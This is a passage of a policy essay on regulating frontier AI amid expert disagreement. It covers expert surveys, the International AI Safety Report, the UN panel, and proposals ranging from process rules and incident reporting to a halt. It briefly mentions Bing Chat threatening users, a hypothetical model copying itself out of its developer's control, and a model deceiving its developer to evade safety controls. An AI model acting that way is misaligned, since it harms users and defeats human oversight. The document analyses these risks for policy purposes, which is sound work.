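| No ignorance, logarithmic pooling | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Each expert 30% reliable, Dempster's rule | 0.054 | 0.56 |
| Everything short of certainty is ignorance, either rule | 0.25 | 1 |

In the fourth row, an analyst trusts each expert only 30 per cent and treats the other 70 per cent as ignorance, an adjustment Lohn describes. In the last row, the worried expert's remaining 75 per cent and the sceptic's remaining 99.9 per cent both count as ignorance. The same two opinions can give a Belief of 0.00025 or 0.25, a thousandfold range that is wider than the gap between the experts.

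Logarithmic pooling gives the most sensible single number here, 1.8 per cent, because it stays between the two estimates. But it handles triplets awkwardly. It multiplies the ignorance figures, so one expert who claims to have none reduces the pooled ignorance to zero, however much the others admit. Lohn also says the method gives the same answer whatever order an analyst combines three experts in, and that simple averaging would not, but averaging does equally well in his example. The method's real advantage, which Elkin and Pettigrew describe, is that experts can update on new evidence before or after pooling without changing the result.

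Lohn concedes that having several rules with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility try to quantify the unknowable as much as probabilities do. His two extra questions are more useful than his arithmetic. From the answers, an official can learn that one expert is confident and the other is mostly guessing, which she could not learn from a combined figure.

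### The International AI Safety Report

Governments mostly learn what experts think about AI through official reports. The governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a regular review of the science. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and how to make it safer. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

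The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, said that expert opinion on losing control of AI varied greatly. Some experts thought a loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Describing these views separately is more honest than giving a compromise figure. But "some" could mean five experts or fifty, so readers can't tell whether the field is divided or has only a few dissenters.

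### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region, serve for three years and sit in a personal capacity, with Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel will also issue briefs on particular topics, according to a United Nations announcement, and its co-chairs will report to the General Assembly up to twice a year.

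The panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. In a disclaimer, its members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and add that none of them has to endorse every point. They affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". An earlier UN advisory body used almost the same words in *Governing AI for Humanity*, but called its text a "majority consensus". Readers cannot tell from either statement which points members rejected, or how many members did so.

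The panel presents disagreement about economics well. It gives forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It traces much of the difference to assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and whether new kinds of work appear. It puts a study showing a 15 per cent relative fall in employment among young Americans in exposed jobs next to Danish data showing almost no effect, and suggests that different institutions may explain the contrast. It also reports that some experts see AI interference in recent elections and others reject that description. These passages show officials what to look up next.

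The panel is much less informative about catastrophe, the question on which the surveys find experts furthest apart. In its executive summary, the panel writes that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel gives no probability there and mentions no split among experts. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and one who puts it at 25 per cent could both agree that it "may" happen. By contrast, the geneticists who set a radiation limit in 1956 published their estimates, even though they disagreed by a factor of a hundred.

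The panel had understandable reasons for this. It had four months, and any single number would have dominated the headlines. Its members also had to find wording that experts from the United States, China, Russia and about 35 other countries could accept. Members who disagree about the odds can still agree with the summary that governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which they must act before the evidence arrives or risk acting too late. But an official facing that dilemma needs to know how much the experts disagree about what the evidence will show.

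Outsiders have focused on the panel's independence. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), the Secretary-General called it "fully independent". According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, neither the panel's preliminary report nor the documents that organise the panel explains how it will stay independent of industry or governments. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, thinks the panel must balance independence and expertise with political legitimacy, and these can conflict, since a government may trust a panel more if it had a say in choosing it.

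The expert bodies are also not independent of each other. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Aleksandra Korolova, a member of the UN panel, is an author of the Delphi study, and many of its authors also answered its questions. Such overlap is normal in a young field and is not evidence of bias. But a minister should not count two reports that reach the same conclusion as independent findings, for the same reason that Dempster's rule fails when experts have read the same papers.

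The panel could make its 2027 report more useful without forcing its members to agree. For each major finding, it could print how many of the 40 members endorse it, as the Bank of England's committee does with interest rate decisions. For catastrophic outcomes, it could publish each member's answers to Lohn's three questions, anonymously if necessary, along with the definition of catastrophe each member used. Governments could then tell whether the panel wrote "may" because its members held similar views or because two opposing camps could both accept the word.

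## Proposals for regulating frontier AI without expert agreement

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI, although experts disagreed deeply about the danger. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and barred developers from releasing any that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, asking for rules "rooted in science and fact". The newsletter Transformer reported a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based" AI policy around the debate, many of them from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

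### Better evidence first

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and sixteen other researchers made the demand more carefully in a 2024 article, and a group of twenty published a revised version in *Science* in July 2025. They think the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before a government adopts "highly committal" policy. They also want governments to consider marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

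The revised version does ask governments to act now. They would encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety work and collect reports of harm once people are using the models. They would also protect independent researchers who try to break a model's safeguards in good faith, since many companies' terms of service forbid this. These steps all produce evidence, which the group assumes will arrive in time to be useful. That assumption carries little risk for people who expect AI to change society over decades. But someone who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 per cent may expect that no evidence short of the catastrophe itself would convince everybody.

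In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Bommasani also calls for researchers to work on agreement directly. He notes that many researchers produce evidence and that the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but he found no institution for forming a consensus about it, though he wrote this before the UN set up its panel. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, take on this role. It could run a year-round working group, invite papers that try to reconcile conflicting results, hold debates, and survey researchers' views before and after the conference.

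One proposal is to start with two questions. The first is which tests of AI models are valid. The EU's AI Act requires developers to use protocols "reflecting the state of the art", but nobody has settled what those are. The second is how to decide which models a law covers. Some researchers favour using the amount of computing power used in training, while others think this is a poor indicator of risk.

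These questions are well chosen because people can answer them without agreeing on whether AI will destroy humanity, and nearly every other proposal needs the answers. Bommasani concedes that the IPCC, in seeking consensus, may have played down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about such possibilities. He also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. Regulators could use a NeurIPS consensus to choose a test of hacking ability, but they would still have to decide what score should stop a release.

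### Rules that make companies produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments won't get evidence about AI risks unless they first make companies produce it. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers, because the documents can turn up in court. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

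Casper and his co-authors separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They grant that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner. For the same reason, they tolerate thresholds based on cost or computing power. If such a threshold catches the wrong company, a process rule gives that company some extra paperwork, whereas a ban could force it to give up a product.

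"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen process rules, including registering models with the government, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents. By its count in February 2025, the EU had nine of the fifteen in full and five in part. Britain and the United States each had one, a government institute for studying AI. Only Brazil and the EU were credited with incident reporting, and Brazil's bill had passed only its Senate.

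Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics. They point out that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article had ties to AI companies that it didn't disclose, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. That was a failing, though the version in *Science* does list its authors' outside interests. But the researchers they criticise now ask for much of what is on Casper and his colleagues' list, so the two groups disagree less than the tobacco comparison suggests. They still disagree mostly about how much proof a ban or a strict limit requires. Casper and his colleagues don't say how much would be enough, so a minister deciding about a particular model can't find the answer in their list.

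### Keeping the ability to act

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, want governments to hold back from heavy regulation and prepare for it at the same time. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that it will arrive within ten years.
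- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
- A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Under one set of proposals, governments would require AI companies to publish their safety policies and to report more sensitive details in confidence. Outside auditors would check the policies and whether companies follow them. Governments would also protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law, help companies guard their models against foreign spies, and create a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency. As an example of how light such duties can be, the proponents cite a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department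 proposed under President Biden. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The department abandoned the rule after Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

Winter and Bullock also want agencies to write the definitions, because agencies can update them faster than legislatures can. SB 1047's cost threshold would soon have been out of date. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a system whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. For a similar reason, Winter and Bullock oppose early federal bans on state AI laws and think Congress should decide what the federal rules are before it overrides the states. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban of that kind from a budget bill.

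The word "radical" refers to money. Proponents argue that governments should spend almost without limit on these measures, because even a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. By that reasoning, a small chance of an unspecified benefit to something enormously important would justify almost any programme, including useless ones. The reasoning also gives a finance ministry no basis for choosing between hiring engineers and paying for tests. The argument for spending more than governments do now is much stronger, since the second and fourth assumptions are hard to deny.

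Bullock (2026) argues that people who are confident that strict regulation is worth its cost should find this middle position inadequate but better than the present situation. Libertarians, he says, might worry that a government given this power will find unnecessary reasons to use it. He answers that companies may also prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands rules. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because they worry about abuse. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, in which they think the government misused such powers to punish the company over a contract.

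### Promises that take effect later

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree now on what to do if it does. Several companies have written policies of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards when a model crosses a defined level. However, each company decides for itself whether its model has reached that level.

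A sceptic gives up little by promising to accept safeguards if a trigger is met, as long as he expects that it never will be. His agreement is worth something only if he would still accept the safeguards once the trigger was met. The record so far is not encouraging. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

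Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies concentrate on preventing harm and barely cover how companies, governments and the operators of power grids or hospitals would work together if prevention failed. For instance, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself further. No company's policy sets out who should do what in that case, so the people responsible would be discussing it for the first time during a crisis.

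Mengesha relates this to experiments on climate cooperation, in which players contribute money to keep the group from crossing a dangerous threshold. Cooperation collapses when players don't know where the threshold is, even among those who would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to contribute too little. AI companies have a similar reason to invest too little in safety, and disagreement among experts about where the danger begins makes the problem worse.

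His remedy is a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what money they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

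The registry could work for people who disagree about probabilities, because a company can say what it would do after a model escapes without saying how likely that is. But companies have reasons to stay vague, as Mengesha admits. A precise plan shows regulators and competitors how much a company would give up, and binds managers who would rather stay free to decide later. Unless a government can compel companies to file plans and can check them, the registry might collect documents no more binding than companies' current policies, which they can rewrite.

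### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They want policy to reduce uncertainty, and they think the main defence against catastrophe should be resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They warn that drastic measures against a supposed superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

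Narayanan and Kapoor developed their policy argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. Nuclear inspectors can monitor enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no comparable material to monitor, because its basic methods are public and models that anyone can download are at most months behind the best ones. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to restrict downloadable models and license new releases, and would probably have to tighten the rules repeatedly. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather check orders for synthetic DNA, help schools, hospitals and power grids find their security flaws, and pay people who report such flaws, all of which help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

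Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the history of hacking. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders, who had the same programs, used them to make software safer. They admit that the early years of the internet were painful, when teenagers could bring down major websites, and they expect the AI transition to be rough too.

This is persuasive about attacks by people but much less reassuring to someone who fears the AI system itself, because screening DNA orders does little against a system that can find a way around people's defences. Their argument also depends on downloadable models staying only a few months behind the best ones. If the gap grew to several years, restricting the best models would give defenders far more time. They accept that even with a short gap, tests before release could give defenders a useful head start.

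### What opposed camps can agree on

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that AI policy needed an incompletely theorized agreement. At the time, researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, had little to do with those worried about future superintelligence. Stix and Maas thought the two groups could support many of the same policies without first settling which problem mattered more.

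Four years later, Narayanan and Kapoor tried this with some of their strongest critics, who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly become superintelligent. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft of a joint statement, which Asterisk published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The statement grew out of a July 2025 workshop where participants from both camps looked for firm disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

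Both camps want developers to be open about their safety measures, and both want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that AI should not yet control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and that it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret. *AI 2027* warns of a runaway process that nobody outside could check. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, but still want the information shared. The agreement isn't spurious in Mongin's sense, since each camp would still want these measures if it adopted the other's forecast.

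The statement covers only the next few years. The *AI 2027* writers agree that AI is a fairly normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best humans can, and they gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for that point. After that, they expect most methods of controlling AI to fail unless researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably behave as people intend. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic", because the *AI 2027* side expects self-improving AI to make the other side's calculations irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor have explained in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, why a middle ground is hard to find. The common ground could therefore shrink quickly if progress is faster than both camps expected in 2025.

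The statement's six signatories also left out some of the positions that are hardest to reconcile. None of them wanted to leave AI entirely to the market, and the statement doesn't discuss halting AI development.

### The case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want an international agreement to stop the development of more capable AI. They assume that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone and that nobody would get a second try. The book's website addresses expert disagreement in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*.

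Two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn about superintelligence, while the third, Yann LeCun, dismisses the danger. On one view, this disagreement is a sign of an immature field. In most fields, immaturity is reassuring because people can't build powerful technology before they understand the basics. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, for example, could not have built an atomic bomb. But AI companies train systems whose inner workings they don't understand, so they can build something powerful while the arguments continue.

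The argument has some force. Physicists on the Manhattan Project could calculate that a bomb wouldn't set the atmosphere on fire, but nobody can do a comparable calculation for a future AI system. Still, an immature field is also a poor basis for confidence that everyone will die, and the website concedes that disagreement doesn't prove the book's thesis. The claim that those who dismiss the danger offer little counterargument is also unfair, since LeCun argues that gradual progress will leave time for safeguards.

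Winter and Bullock reject a halt partly because research would continue in authoritarian countries. They also answer the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit, arguing that AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so its benefits could be just as large as its risks. This shows that the possibility of an infinite loss isn't enough to decide the question, but not that AI is as likely to prevent such a loss as to cause one. They ultimately rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this record couldn't include a technology that killed everyone.

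### What governments have adopted

The table compares four measures with the proposals they most resemble.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, don't punish certain whistleblowers | Process regulation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety policies and report incidents | Process regulation |
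| EU rules on the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | Optionality, with binding duties |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls and hire outside auditors, voluntarily | Companies' own promises |

California's second attempt at a frontier AI law dropped SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which suggests that process rules are easier to pass than such bans. The new law protects only whistleblowers whose jobs include handling catastrophic risks, so Winter and Bullock want a broader federal law.

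The EU goes further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and, if necessary, order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. This is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend, since the Commission receives information regularly and holds a stronger power in reserve. But the EU also requires developers to reduce serious risks, so it already sets some substantive rules. The White House accord includes auditors, which both *AI 2027* and its critics favour, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

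US Executive Order 14409 also provides for testing models against classified benchmarks. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the order's "trusted partners" have no established criteria to meet. Secrecy is sensible for tests about weapons, but officials can't use secret results to persuade a sceptical public.

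None of these measures requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Even shared measures have made little progress in Congress. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that they had not yet seen concrete federal action on transparency, audits or protection for independent researchers.

### Incident reporting on each view

Mandatory incident reporting should be one of the easiest measures to agree on. Casper and his co-authors want it because it produces evidence, and Winter and Bullock want it because it trains officials to handle sensitive information. Narayanan and Kapoor can use the reports to strengthen defences, while Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors can use them to watch for signs that a company is losing control of its systems. A libertarian may object to the cost, though a company with no incidents would have little to do.

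However, these groups may support reporting without expecting it to change their minds. Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict a type of model. Allowing the model causes a loss of 100 if it is dangerous and none if it is harmless, while restricting it causes a loss of 10 if it is dangerous and 5 if it is harmless. Restriction is then better whenever the chance of danger is above 5.3 per cent. Suppose also that two years of reports would reveal an alarming series of incidents 60 per cent of the time if the model is dangerous and 5 per cent of the time if it is harmless.

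| Chance of danger now | After alarming reports | After two quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (sceptic) | 1.2%, allow | 0.04%, allow |
| 4% (undecided official) | 33%, restrict | 1.7%, allow |
| 25% (worried expert) | 80%, restrict | 12%, restrict |

The sceptic would allow the model and the worried expert would restrict it, whatever the reports showed. The reports would have to be about 56 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a harmless one to change the sceptic's decision. They are useful to the official in between, whose expected loss falls from 4 to about 2.1. That is a good reason to require reporting, since undecided people often make the decision, but it won't end the dispute between the other two.

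Disagreement about catastrophic risk also affects what counts as an incident. California's definition includes cases in which a model causes death or injury after escaping its developer's control, which are easy to recognise. It also includes cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer who thinks catastrophe almost impossible may honestly conclude that a deception doesn't qualify, while a more worried one would report it. Regulators would learn more if companies had to report every such deception and officials judged the risk.

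A company that must report what it finds may also look less carefully, so reporting works better with outside audits. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, reports could miss the most important failure because it would kill everyone who could report it. The two could still support reporting as long as governments didn't treat it as a substitute for halting AI development.

### Licences, pauses and bans

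The rival camps take opposing positions on whether developers should need permission to release a model. Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse it for anything more capable than today's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think licensing would give governments lasting control over what people may build and publish, and wouldn't hold back the spread of dangerous abilities for long. Winter and Bullock reject a regime that authorises only systems already proven safe, and call a treaty against frontier development both bad policy and politically unrealistic. Casper and his co-authors don't settle the question. More openness would improve the debate, but under licensing someone must decide who bears the burden of proof, and the camps disagree about that.

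A short delay before release comes closest to a compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access may help for a while by giving defenders time to fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic did this with its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. A government could require such a delay, but it would expect the release to go ahead afterwards, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent.

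Winter and Bullock's idea of keeping options open can also support a pause, because governments can let developers resume work later but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Winter and Bullock would answer that rules are hard to remove, and that a country that pauses may lose its influence over a technology that others keep developing. Which course leaves governments with more choices depends on how dangerous the next models are and whether other countries would also pause, and experts disagree about both.

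Meanwhile, the law already sets a default, as it did for glyphosate. A developer in the United States may release a new model unless someone acts to stop it. A government that postpones the question while it hires experts and collects reports is therefore allowing development to continue. That may be the right decision, but officials should defend it as a decision, including to people who think continued development could kill them.
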